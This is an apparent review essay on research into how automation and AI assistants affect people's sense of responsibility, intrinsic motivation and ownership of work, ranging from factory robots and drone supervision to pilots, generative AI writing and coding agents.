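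Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found what looks like the opposite. Across four studies, 1,801 people read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against some applicants. The first member was a person, and the second was either another person or an AI system. The story didn't reveal which of them had caused the mistake. Participants rated the first member's responsibility from 0 to 100, and in some versions they imagined being that member.

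| Study and mistake | Whose responsibility | Teammate is a person | Teammate is an AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | One's own | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| 2: irresponsible lending | Someone else's | 51.4 | 65.6 | 14.2 |
| 2: filing error | Someone else's | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| 3: irresponsible lending | One's own | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
| 4: discrimination | Someone else's | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |
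| 4: discrimination | One's own | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |

The researchers didn't preregister the studies, but the effect appeared in all six comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues emphasise that people assigned more responsibility even to themselves, which goes against the usual tendency to protect oneself. People in the fourth study still rated themselves 8 to 10 points lower than they rated someone else in the same position, but having an AI teammate raised ratings by roughly the same amount. People with an AI teammate rated their own responsibility at 55.6, almost the same as the 55.1 that others gave to someone with a human teammate.

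Much of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. The vacuum cleaner study compared using a robot with doing the work oneself, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared working with an AI with working with another person. Suppose someone's felt responsibility for a mistake is 90 when they work alone, 60 with an AI and 50 with a colleague (invented numbers). Automation would then lower responsibility by 30 points compared with working alone, but raise it by 10 compared with working with a colleague. Felt responsibility may well fall when a company gives a lone worker an AI assistant, but it may rise for the remaining worker when software replaces one member of a two-person team. To confirm this, researchers would need to test all three arrangements in one experiment.

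Some of the rest may be because Nyilasy and colleagues' participants only imagined the loan decisions. They had no memory of weighing up an applicant or clicking through a recommendation, so they had to reason about who ought to be responsible. A loan officer who had followed the software's advice fifty times that morning might feel that the next decision wasn't theirs, while still agreeing in principle that loan officers should answer for loans.

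Another explanation is how independent the machine seems. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the AI as less autonomous than a human teammate, and that this accounted for the effect, while whether they thought the AI had a mind did not. Software that works within rules set by others looks like an employee following orders, so people blame the human teammate, who was free to object. A robot that moves around the living room by itself may look more independent, even if it is much less capable than the bank's software.

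*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment in which people gave a robot more blame or credit when it behaved autonomously, even though the autonomous behaviour didn't directly contribute to the task. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, people considered a supervisor more responsible for wrongdoing by a supervised AI than by a fully autonomous one. If people accept extra responsibility alongside an AI because they see it as having little autonomy, that extra responsibility should shrink as they come to see such systems as more independent.

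The effect may also depend on nobody knowing who made the mistake. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 people, using descriptions of humans and machines that either followed or broke the relevant norms in driving, medicine and military decisions. People blamed whichever one had broken the norms, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. Perhaps people rely on the idea that humans are in charge only when they can't tell what each side did. Results for machines acting alone are less consistent. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held a self-driving car less responsible for an accident than a human driver, and another in which they judged a crash more harshly when automation had caused it.

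### Assistants that are too good or too eager

Whether people regard a result as their own may also depend on how capable the assistant is and how often it takes the initiative. In *The New Social Image*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) showed 50 people videos of a meeting in which a team leader worked with colleagues and an AI. The AI was either highly competent or not, and either volunteered help or didn't. Some participants judged the situation as if they were the person working with the AI, and others as if they were that person's colleagues.

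People generally rated ownership of the result higher when the AI was less competent or less proactive, and they also found the work more meaningful and satisfying. This fits the inspection experiments, where people who thought more highly of the system rated their own contribution lower. The effect sometimes depended on whose job people were judging. For example, a less proactive AI improved job satisfaction more when people judged their own job than when they judged a colleague's.

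Competence and proactivity are separate design problems, so making assistants worse would be an odd remedy. A highly competent assistant can still wait until someone asks. But the participants watched videos and had no results of their own to answer for. Also, a person who thinks "the AI did the good part" may still expect the blame if it fails.

Sharing work with an AI can also make people feel more capable. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues (2023) in which an AI delegated some of the work to people. This increased people's self-efficacy, or belief in their own ability, which in turn made them more satisfied with the task, whether or not they knew about the delegation. If an AI passes on the cases a person handles well, that person may succeed more often, even though the AI decides who does what.

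### Does having to answer for the result make people more careful?

If automation makes people feel less responsible, an organisation might try to compensate by making them accountable, in the hope that people who expect to explain a decision will check it. This matters because, according to *Rethinking personhood and agency*, people who feel less responsible for an outcome are often more willing to tolerate harm.

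In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied two kinds of error: missing a problem because an automated aid didn't report it, and following the aid's advice when more reliable information contradicted it. People who had to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of these errors.

In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling professional pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Perhaps professional pilots already know that they will have to answer for a flight, so an experimenter's instructions add little. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link in an analysis after the fact, and conscientious pilots may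 simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

Both experiments gave people something to check the automation against. When people have nothing to check it against, holding them accountable can make them more anxious but no more useful, or lead them to interfere. The weaker inspectors with the good system were already too involved, and pressing them to take more responsibility for each item could easily have made their decisions worse.

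In the cheese factory, an operator who accepted the managers' verdict on the ruined milk might decide to inspect every tank before washing it. The inspections would take 36 hours a day, at 15 minutes for each of the 144 daily alerts.

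## What does running and monitoring automated machinery do to operators' motivation?

In the cheese factory, the operator's best response to every alert is to press the same button. Whether or not operators feel responsible for the milk, this job gives them little reason to take an interest in the work. It may be dull because the machinery does too much, because so little goes wrong, or because someone else decides what to do when something does. The reason matters to an employer, who can give operators more say without removing any of the automation.

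### Is control rewarding in itself?

People mostly act to get something they want, but Eitam, Kennedy and Higgins (2013), in *Motivation from control*, argue that people also respond to control itself, whatever they gain by it. In their experiments, people were more motivated to perform when their actions had an effect they could perceive, even if it was trivial and always the same. The effect increased motivation only when people could firmly establish that they controlled it, and the increase didn't come from having more information about how well they were doing.

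Penton, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of action–outcome contingency on motivation from control*, describe a theory that actions that give people a strong sense of agency are rewarding in themselves, so people become more inclined to choose them. If that is right, supervising machinery should provide little of this reward, because the operator acts only occasionally and a large plant may take minutes to respond.

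Later experiments have mostly measured how fast people respond. *Immediate action effects motivate actions based on the stimulus–response relationship* reports four experiments in which people reacted faster when their actions had an immediate effect than when the effect came late or not at all. In the last experiment, people made the same movement in response to different stimuli, and made it faster when they associated the stimulus with an immediate effect. This suggests that people learn that a particular action works in a particular situation, rather than just becoming keener to press buttons.

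*How agency shapes behavior and performance* points out that the immediate effects followed wrong responses as well as right ones, which weakens that evidence. It also describes an experiment closer to monitoring, in which people with and without ADHD had to respond only to rare sequences of colours. Both groups raised fewer false alarms when their responses had an immediate effect than when the effect was delayed by 400 ms. If the effect had simply made people eager to respond, false alarms should have increased.

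The theory is better at explaining why people dislike unresponsive controls than why they lose interest in their work. If every button on a control panel flashed when touched, operators might press the buttons a fraction of a second sooner, but nobody would expect them to find the job more interesting.

### Who deals with the faults?

One can test whether automation itself is to blame by keeping the machinery the same and changing the job around it. Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990), in *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, did this with operators of computer-controlled assembly machines. At first, the operators ran and monitored the machines but left problems to specialists such as engineers, the more common arrangement at the time. After the redesign, the operators dealt with most problems themselves.

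After the change, the machines stood idle for less time, especially the less predictable, "high-variance" ones. Operators also reported more intrinsic job satisfaction and less work pressure. The amount of automation can't explain the improvement, because the machines performed as many operations as before and only who handled the problems had changed. The drop in pressure is surprising, since the operators had taken on more. Perhaps waiting beside a stopped machine for an engineer is more stressful than getting it running again.

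Operators could reduce downtime by avoiding that wait, which would shorten each stoppage, or by learning to prevent faults, which would make stoppages rarer. Evidence from a similar redesign, in which operators of computer-controlled machine tools learned basic maintenance, favours prevention. Operators who can keep a machine from stopping have become better at their job, and according to self-determination theory, that should make the work more motivating.

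The study doesn't isolate the effect of discretion, though, because the operators gained authority, more varied work and more chances to use their skills all at once. Any of these could have made the job more satisfying. Intrinsic job satisfaction also means being satisfied with the content of a job, such as its responsibilities, and someone can be satisfied with those without finding the work interesting.

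Managers have considerable choice in how they design such jobs. Burnes (1988), in *New technology and job design*, studied nine engineering companies over three years as they introduced and used computer-controlled machine tools. Burnes emphasises managers' values and competence and each company's structures and practices, and rejects the view that the technology determines the jobs. Two people at identical machines can therefore have quite different jobs, even though the same number of steps is automated.

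### A factory's first robot

Automation can improve some parts of a job and make others worse. Argote, Goodman and Schkade (1983), in *The Human Side of Robotics*, interviewed workers at a metalworking factory about two and a half months before and after it installed its first robot. The robot loaded and unloaded two milling machines, and one person on each of the three shifts ran the robot and both machines.

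All three operators agreed that the robot had taken over the heavy and tiring part of the work. One said, "Now it's mainly watching". The operators also had to program the robot and set up three machines instead of two. They felt more responsible and more stressed, and had less time to talk to other people. One found monitoring more boring than handling the metal, but was satisfied because plenty of manual setting-up remained. The operators were about as satisfied as before with most aspects of the job.

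Wall, Corbett and colleagues, in *Advanced manufacturing technology and work design*, propose that such machinery affects operators through four features of their jobs: control, cognitive demand, responsibility for production and social interaction. The robot gave its operators more to think about and more responsibility, but less social interaction. A worker could welcome the first two changes and resent the third, which may explain why overall satisfaction hardly changed.

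The robot operators felt more pressure as their responsibilities grew, while the operators of the assembly machines felt less pressure. This was possibly because management expected the robot operators to keep the robot going, but engineering and maintenance staff were responsible for getting it to work. The robot was also new and expensive, so some of the stress may have worn off later. The robot operators were three volunteers who received a lot of recognition for running the factory's first robot, so their experience is weak evidence about operators in general.

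Most of the 25 people interviewed in the department after the robot arrived thought that it had reduced fatigue and the number of boring jobs. They were less sure that it had made the work safer. Before it arrived, 41 per cent of those interviewed expected it to make accidents less likely, but only 21 per cent thought afterwards that it had. The share who thought it made accidents more likely rose from 11 to 29 per cent. Argote and colleagues didn't check these opinions against the company's records.

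*Does robotization affect job quality?* (2022) covers far more workplaces, using data on European regions from 1995 to 2005. Work became more intense where the number of robots increased, but the analysis found no effect on the physical environment or on workers' skills and discretion. Effects on both were plausible because robots can take over heavy and repetitive tasks, which should make work healthier, but also require standardised processes, which could reduce workers' autonomy. Regional averages can hide gains in some factories and losses in others, as would be expected if managers largely decide how much discretion to leave to operators.

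More discretion doesn't help everyone, either. *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies* examines people working with cobots, robots designed to work alongside humans. In one production unit, operators had a lot of freedom to make decisions and were encouraged to explore the cobot's programs. Nine of the 12 operators returned usable questionnaires. Most reported that their job had gained variety, complexity and feedback, and that they did more of a whole piece of work. Yet many reported less autonomy. The researchers suggest that this much freedom was too much for some people. Alternatively, being free to change a robot's program may not make up for having to work at the robot's pace. With nine people, it is hard to choose between these explanations.

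### Four hours with little to do

Factory operators usually have something to load, set up or repair, but people who supervise highly automated systems may have almost nothing to do for hours. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues studied this with a four-hour simulation (*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, 2013). Hart's *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010) describes the simulation in more detail.

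Each participant supervised four unmanned vehicles that searched for targets and tracked them. Software planned the vehicles' routes and prompted the participant to review the plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants also had to identify targets and approve attacks on hostile ones, but there were only four targets, and a new one became detectable only once an hour. Participants sat in a mock control room in groups of three, with snacks, magazines, the internet and their phones available. They received $125, and the best performer could win a $250 gift card.

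Hart analysed 30 participants. The mission required them to act for only 1.9 per cent of the four-hour session, or about four and a half minutes, but they kept themselves busy for 11.4 per cent of it, about 27 minutes, by requesting new plans and ordering extra searches. They spent 34 per cent of the session concentrating on the screen, 22 per cent watching it while doing something else, and 44 per cent not paying attention to it. Concentration declined over the session.

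Hart concludes that people crave at least a moderate workload. The participants clearly wanted something to do, but 27 minutes of activity in four hours is hardly moderate. They were distracted for nearly four times as long, mostly by phones, email, homework and books. The extra activity suggests that they kept some interest in the mission, just as the time people chose to spend on Deci's puzzle suggested interest in the puzzle. But the gift card gave them another reason to make an effort.

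Busier operators found and destroyed targets more quickly, but their vehicles did worse at tracking, which the software handled best when left alone. Each additional percentage point of busy time was associated with a 0.64-point drop in the share of time that the vehicles tracked their targets. Bored operators who look for something to do may therefore interfere with the automation.

The experiment can't establish that the low event rate caused the distraction, because nobody did a busy version of the job for four hours. Hart had meant the three prompting schedules to keep people busy for 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the time, but the required work actually took 2.4, 1.7 and 1.6 per cent. Over the whole session, the busiest group had only about two minutes more required work than the least busy group. An earlier experiment with more work lasted ten minutes, too short for much boredom to set in.

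In Cummings and colleagues' drone study, the best performer paid the most attention, and people who concentrated more tended to do better, although this relationship was only borderline significant (p = 0.056). MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reports that operators were less bored and performed better with a little distraction, but the results don't support that, because the researchers didn't compare people with and without distractions. They did find that distraction need not ruin performance. The second-best participant was distracted for almost a third of the session but scored only 1 per cent lower than the best, because he kept switching his attention back to the task. Four of the top five were distracted more than a third of the time. An employer therefore can't assume that operators with good results are interested in the job.

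### What pilots think about

In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) studied 18 airline pilots with an average of 11,000 flying hours. Each pilot flew an approach to New York in a Boeing 747 simulator and had to pass certain points at set altitudes and speeds. The automation steered the aircraft along its route throughout. The pilots could also let it plan and manage the descent, or they could decide when to descend and dial in each altitude themselves. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else to do with the flight, or something unrelated.

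| Situation | Answers | Task at hand | Rest of the flight | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less automation | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| More automation | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing a required altitude or speed | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting the requirements | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Operating the automation's controls | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Not operating them | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |

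With more automation, pilots thought less about the immediate task and more about the rest of the flight, as designers hope. They didn't think about unrelated things more often. At both levels of automation, their minds wandered when the flight was going well and their hands were idle.

This is some evidence, though not strong, against blaming the number of automated operations. Only 24 answers came from the less automated condition, and both conditions were highly automated. The pilots also chose the level of automation themselves, and may have used more when they expected a routine descent. A wandering mind also doesn't necessarily indicate a lack of motivation. Casner and Schooler cite research suggesting that people spend about 30 per cent of their waking lives thinking about something other than what they are doing. Pilots whose minds wander mainly when nothing needs their attention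 may be judging when they need to concentrate.

Casner and Schooler suggest that reliable automation gives pilots little incentive to think beyond the steps needed to operate it, so removing its remaining faults might only make their minds wander more. UC Santa Barbara reports that in a later study by the pair, pilots monitoring a flight without interruptions had unrelated thoughts up to 50 per cent of the time and often missed events as a result. Interruptions such as calls from air traffic control reduced fatigue but also caused pilots to miss things. Extra tasks can therefore keep people occupied without keeping their attention on the system they are supposed to monitor.

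### Work that people don't miss

Sadeghian and Hassenzahl argue in *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction* (2023) that systems on the way to full automation produce disengagement and stress instead of more meaningful work. They cite a study in which even adaptive cruise control, which leaves the driver to steer, made driving less meaningful. But they also quote the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who said she wouldn't want to fix her car's engine even if it had a perfect interface for doing so. Drivers in the cruise control study lost part of an activity they enjoyed, whereas few people would miss lifting metal bars onto a milling machine.

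There is also evidence that automation can increase operators' control over their work. Argote and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which workers in more automated organisations reported feeling more control and responsibility than those in less automated ones. In *The Impact of Automation on Job Characteristics*, automation increased autonomy and the coordination of work, while exertion and skill requirements stayed the same. One reason may be that workers who no longer have to feed a machine by hand have time to decide how best to run it.

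In the same research, automation strengthened several features of the job, including operators' discretion over production decisions, but this discretion was unrelated to job satisfaction. That complicates the case for discretion as a solution. Some operators may not value making such decisions, or may value it only when they have the skills and information to decide well.

### What does the damage?

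The number of automated operations is the weakest of the three explanations. Operators at the assembly machines became more satisfied without any reduction in automation, and satisfaction stayed about the same when the metalworking factory added a robot. The amount of automation still matters indirectly, because a machine that does more usually leaves a person less to decide or do.

A low event rate more convincingly explains wandering attention. Pilots' thoughts strayed when all was going well, and people supervising unmanned vehicles looked for other things to do. But attention and motivation are different, and none of these studies varied the event rate enough to show its effect on how interesting people find a job. Even *Boredom in the Workplace* (2016), a review that specifically covers supervisory control, describes automation only as "possibly increasing tedium".

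The best evidence suggests that losing discretion over faults reduces operators' intrinsic job satisfaction, since Wall and colleagues' redesign restored that discretion, along with more varied and skilled work. Losing discretion over planning may do similar harm, though the evidence is less direct. Casner (2014) found that airline pilots' manual control skills were mostly intact even when they rarely practised them. Pilots had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or deciding on the next navigational step. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was on. The study doesn't show which came first, but people who stop planning could well lose both the skill and the interest.

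The value of discretion also depends on how often operators have events to deal with. The redesign reduced downtime most on the least predictable assembly machines, where operators presumably had the most use for their new authority. Authority over faults is worth much less on very reliable machinery, such as that in the cheese factory, where the operator would have to deal with a faulty sensor only about once a month. The more reliable a machine becomes, the more its operator's interest has to come from decisions that arise when nothing is broken, such as what to make next and how to set the machine up for it.

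## What does working with generative AI do to intrinsic motivation and ownership?

Someone who supervises reliable machinery can still take an interest in planning the work. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, can take over the planning too. A manager can ask it for an employee's entire performance review, including what to praise and what to criticise. This may change how much the manager enjoys the task and whether they think of the review as their own. Enjoyment and ownership are separate questions, and many studies address only one of them.

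### Losing the help

The best-known experiments examine what happens when people go back to working without AI. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people, who did office tasks such as writing a Facebook post or an email. Some people used ChatGPT for a first task and then did a second without it, while others did both unaided (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

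AI improved people's work on the first task, but the improvement didn't carry over to the second. People who had used AI felt more in control when they then worked alone. But their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11 per cent and their boredom rose by 20 per cent, according to the researchers' own account in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*. People who worked alone on both tasks stayed about the same, so the changes weren't simply due to a duller second task.

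Intrinsic motivation fell 11 per cent from the assisted task to the unassisted one. That drop can't show that the assisted task was dull, although Braun's headline says that AI makes employees "bored with their jobs". Three different situations would each produce the same drop, as some invented ratings of intrinsic motivation from 1 to 7 show.

| Situation | With AI | Then alone | Alone both times |
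|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes the first task more interesting | 5.0 | 4.45 | 4.45, then 4.45 |
| AI makes no difference until it is gone | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.5, then 4.5 |
| AI makes the first task duller, and losing it is worse still | 4.0 | 3.56 | 4.5, then 4.5 |

In every row, people are more motivated with AI than after losing it. In the first row, AI does no harm, since people enjoy the help and their motivation then returns to normal. Only a comparison with people doing the same task without AI can show whether assisted work is less interesting.

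Wu and colleagues found that people's sense of control rose while their motivation fell, so a designer can't assume that restoring that sense will also restore their interest. This needn't contradict self-determination theory, because the participants didn't choose to give up ChatGPT and may have felt less competent without it.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 participants to measure what people do after losing AI help, rather than asking how they feel. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that had the solutions ready. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and anyone could press a "skip" button. People who had used the assistant skipped 20 per cent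 of the last three problems, compared with 11 per cent among those who never had it.

That gap is probably overstated. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. This rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more of the weaker participants remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The skip rates were then 10 and 7 per cent, which is not a reliable difference.

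How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later skipped 13 per cent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5 per cent. The two groups had done about equally well beforehand, but they had chosen for themselves how to use the AI. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation that doesn't depend on ability, but it probably does to some extent. The people who had asked for answers also solved fewer problems, and people are more tempted to skip a problem when they have had less practice at solving it.

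### Is assisted work less interesting in itself?

An experiment by Lee, Yin, Jia and a fourth colleague comes closer to answering this because it compared people doing the same task with and without AI. The preregistered experiment had 269 participants. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes them as professionals in human resources, communications and management, who wrote texts like those they produce at work. One group wrote without AI, a second copied and pasted the AI's output, and a third wrote a draft and then used AI to refine it. Afterwards, everyone wrote a second text without AI.

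People rated copying up to 29 per cent higher than manual writing for enjoyment and satisfaction with the result. These benefits reversed in the second task, and people who had copied were 21 per cent less satisfied with their second text than people who had written both by hand.

Together with Wu and colleagues' results, this suggests that AI makes office writing more pleasant while people have it and that they notice its absence afterward. Their satisfaction fell below that of people who had never had help, so this wasn't just a return to normal, as in the first row of the table. They may have been comparing their own text with the polished text they had just pasted. People who had drafted first and then refined with AI mostly avoided this drop.

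In the randomised experiment in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates with access to AI learned more about a new topic and enjoyed learning about it more. The AI did some of the writing, so they spent less time on that and more time reading and searching for information, which for many people is the interesting part. According to the paper, though, students who care mainly about the grade are more likely to have AI write the whole essay.

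The strongest contrary evidence comes from creative work. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three experiments with 651 people in the United States and Britain. Intrinsic motivation was lower for AI-assisted work than for work made without AI. Participants also felt less authentic and less positive about the assisted work, and reported more guilt, shame and disgust, which the researchers call the "existential ick".

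This need not conflict with the office experiments. A human resources manager writing a routine email has little enjoyment to lose, while someone who writes songs for pleasure gives up part of their reason for writing. Comparisons of creators' feelings about different pieces of work are also hard to interpret, because people may use AI for the pieces they care less about, which would have been less motivating anyway. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding who used AI and how.

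Findings among workers are mixed. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), software developers were neutral on average about whether AI improves their motivation, and nearly half disagreed that it makes work more fulfilling, though this doesn't mean they thought it made work less fulfilling. They mostly valued AI for saving time and effort.

*Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout* surveyed employees twice and linked AI use to later burnout through intrinsic motivation. The analysis accounts for earlier levels of each, which is better than a single survey. But two rounds can't show that AI use first lowered motivation and that lower motivation then led to burnout. The study also didn't assign employees to use AI, so the link could have another cause. For example, a company short of staff might push its employees to use AI and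 burn them out for other reasons.

### Copying, approving and taking part

The evidence on ownership is more consistent than the evidence on enjoyment. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, people enjoyed the task more when copying than when writing by hand, but copying lowered their sense of ownership by nearly 20 per cent. It also lowered how meaningful they found the work and their self-efficacy (here, confidence that they could do the task without AI) by nearly 10 per cent each.

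It is surprising that ownership didn't fall further, since these people had pasted in a text they hadn't written. But the ownership score, like the ratings of control, has no meaningful zero, so it is safer to rely on the direction of the change and on the comparison with the people who drafted first. Their ownership, self-efficacy and sense of meaning were close to those of people who used no AI.

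Self-efficacy and meaning were still lower after the second, manual task. Penn State takes this to suggest that working without AI doesn't easily undo the damage. But the experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes, so the losses were measured only over minutes, and one piece of writing gave people little chance to recover. Lee and colleagues found similar patterns in real work, including work other than writing, in a separate survey of 270 people, but those people had chosen how to use AI.

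The group that drafted first also differed from the copying group in several ways at once, since they had the ideas, chose the words, put in more effort and worked in a particular order. Wu and colleagues recommend the opposite order, in which AI produces an outline or some initial ideas for people to develop. Lee and colleagues didn't test that order, and people who start from the AI's outline may never find out what they would have said themselves.

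Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, separated the stages more carefully. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on a second day. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working.

| Way of working | Idea and outline | Draft and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Human Confirmation | AI produces them, student approves or rejects | AI produces them, student approves or rejects |
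| Human Creativity | Student works alone | AI produces them, student approves or rejects |
| Copilot | Student and AI work together | Student and AI work together |

Students who only approved or rejected the AI's output, and were told not to contribute ideas, were the least satisfied with the process and with the AI's help. On a seven-point scale, their ratings of how far the process let them achieve what they wanted fell from 5.10 on the first day to 4.31 on the second, though this fall wasn't reliably larger than the changes in the other groups. In essays written afterwards, they expressed less pride in their stories and less sense of partnership with the AI, and one felt "super removed from the content of the story".

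The three groups took about the same time overall, so handing over the idea and the outline lowered satisfaction without saving any more time. The students who made the outline and left all the drafting to the AI were about as satisfied as those who took part throughout, despite writing far less of the text. Who chose the heading also mattered to people in the cockpit simulator.

The order of the days was the same for everyone, so changes from one day to the next could come from practice, tiredness or the novelty of using AI. The comparison between the three groups on the second day doesn't have this problem. It is harder to dismiss the concern that ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old. The students who let it lead complained that its stories were flat and generic, and readers rated these stories lower than those written in the Copilot design. These students may have disliked the process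 partly because it gave them a bad story.

Hosanagar and Ahn expect the gap in satisfaction to persist as AI improves, because they think it reflects a basic wish to exercise judgement. But approving a machine's work isn't always dissatisfying. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, people who copied text were more satisfied with the result than people who wrote by hand. A short work email is easier for an AI to get right than a story, and people are less invested in it. Better models might make approving more satisfying without increasing ownership, and might even reduce ownership, since people who watched Ghosh and colleagues' videos attributed less of it when the AI was more competent.

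Satisfaction is also different from intrinsic motivation. The survey included a question about whether students would use the same process again, but this measures their opinion of the method rather than their interest in writing.

Simply knowing that AI was involved may cause some of the loss. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which people judged identical slogans, some labelled as the work of AI. The label slightly lowered how meaningful people found the task and had a clearer effect on their effort, even though they hadn't worked with an AI or lost any part of the task to one. Similarly, someone who wrote most of a report might see little point in polishing it if everyone in the office assumes it came from a chatbot.

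### When does the result feel like one's own?

According to the theory of psychological ownership, people come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, getting to know it intimately, and investing themselves in it. Approving a finished text offers a little control but not much intimate knowledge or personal investment. The theory also suggests that people could feel ownership of work they did not do themselves, provided they directed and understood it.

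Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own and one that didn't. Only 52 people, recruited through the researchers' own networks and social media, completed the survey, and they were mostly well-educated heavy users of AI. We can't use the survey to estimate how common these feelings are, but it is a good source of hypotheses.

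The clearest hypothesis is that ownership depends on whether the person or the AI leads. One person wrote of a task they disowned, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge". People also disowned text that didn't sound like them. Some thought bad suggestions had helped, because seeing what they didn't want made them realise what they did. If so, an assistant that produces an excellent first version could deprive people of a useful step. This idea would be easy to test by giving people suggestions of different quality and letting them reject as many as they like.

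Another finding suggests that AI help doesn't always reduce ownership. When people were asked whether they could have done the task without AI, 42 per cent said "definitely yes" about the task they felt they owned, compared with 63 per cent about the one they didn't. Two people had long wanted to make illustrated books but couldn't draw, and AI let them create the pictures they had imagined. Using AI takes nothing away from people who have an idea but lack the skill to carry it out.

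The disowned tasks, by contrast, were often routine emails and formatting that people could do well but would rather not do. This also makes the survey hard to interpret, because people may feel no ownership of an email because AI wrote it, or they may have let AI write it because they never cared about it. Lee and colleagues' experiment supports the first explanation, since it assigned some people to copy and others not to, but both explanations can be true.

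Understanding seems to matter as well. One person in Wei and colleagues' survey hardly understood the code that AI had written for them and didn't "even feel responsible for it". *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) looked at this more closely in a Brazilian university course. Eighteen pairs of students had one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines using AI coding agents, which plan changes to a program, edit its files and run tests. The students had been taught a method in which the human is responsible for a written specification and the agent writes code to match it, but agents also wrote at least 69 per cent of the specifications.

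Of the 33 students who answered a questionnaire, 27 per cent agreed that the code was truly theirs. They credited themselves with a median of half the ideas and a fifth of the code. Even so, 52 per cent felt responsible for its defects, including six students who couldn't have changed the code without the agent. Students can evidently feel responsible for code they don't feel they own, at least when a teacher will grade it.

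Students who had read more of the generated code felt more ownership of it (correlation 0.43). The median student had read only 30 per cent. Reading could create ownership by making the code familiar, but students might equally read more of what they already regard as theirs. Ownership correlated more strongly with students' confidence in their own programming (0.57), so the link between reading and ownership may exist partly because good programmers read more code and feel more entitled to call it their own.

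Pinto and colleagues also found no relation between ownership and the agent's recorded share of the work, but their data may have missed one. Both members of a pair received the same score for that share, and it varied little between teams because nearly all of them had delegated most of the code. In 10 of the 14 pairs the researchers could compare, the person who had submitted more of the changes felt more ownership. But those students didn't know the code any better. Directing an agent can apparently make people feel that the result is theirs without teaching them how it works.

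The assignment was also unusual. The three teams that reached 100,000 lines did it with generated filler that their applications never used, and few people would feel proud of that, with or without an agent. Professionals normally have a reason to want the code, and they have to keep working with it for longer than a week.

### Commissioning and checking the work of agents

Many professional programmers now work much as these students did. They tell an agent what to build, watch it, approve some of its actions and check the result. One demand this makes on them, according to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), is to maintain an understanding of code they didn't write. In principle the job resembles supervising a factory machine, except that the programmer used to do the creative part.

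*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, half of them every day. Of these, 72 per cent agreed that agents make coding more enjoyable, and 83 per cent said that agents reduce their workload. Developers who had tried agents and given them up weren't eligible, so the figures overstate how much developers in general like them. They still show that supervising an AI need not be tedious, even for people who have done it for months. The median respondent had used agents for a year, much longer than any of the experiments lasted.

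In the same survey, 63 per cent of the developers rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other things were also more likely to say that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work. But how demanding developers found supervision had little relation to how much they enjoyed coding.

About a quarter of the developers agreed both that agents make coding more enjoyable and that agents have reduced their satisfaction with the work. Hackman and Oldham's model helps explain how both can be true. In that model, the reward comes from knowing that you personally have done well, and people can enjoy their work more while having less of that knowledge. A questionnaire that asked only about enjoyment or only about satisfaction would have missed this combination.

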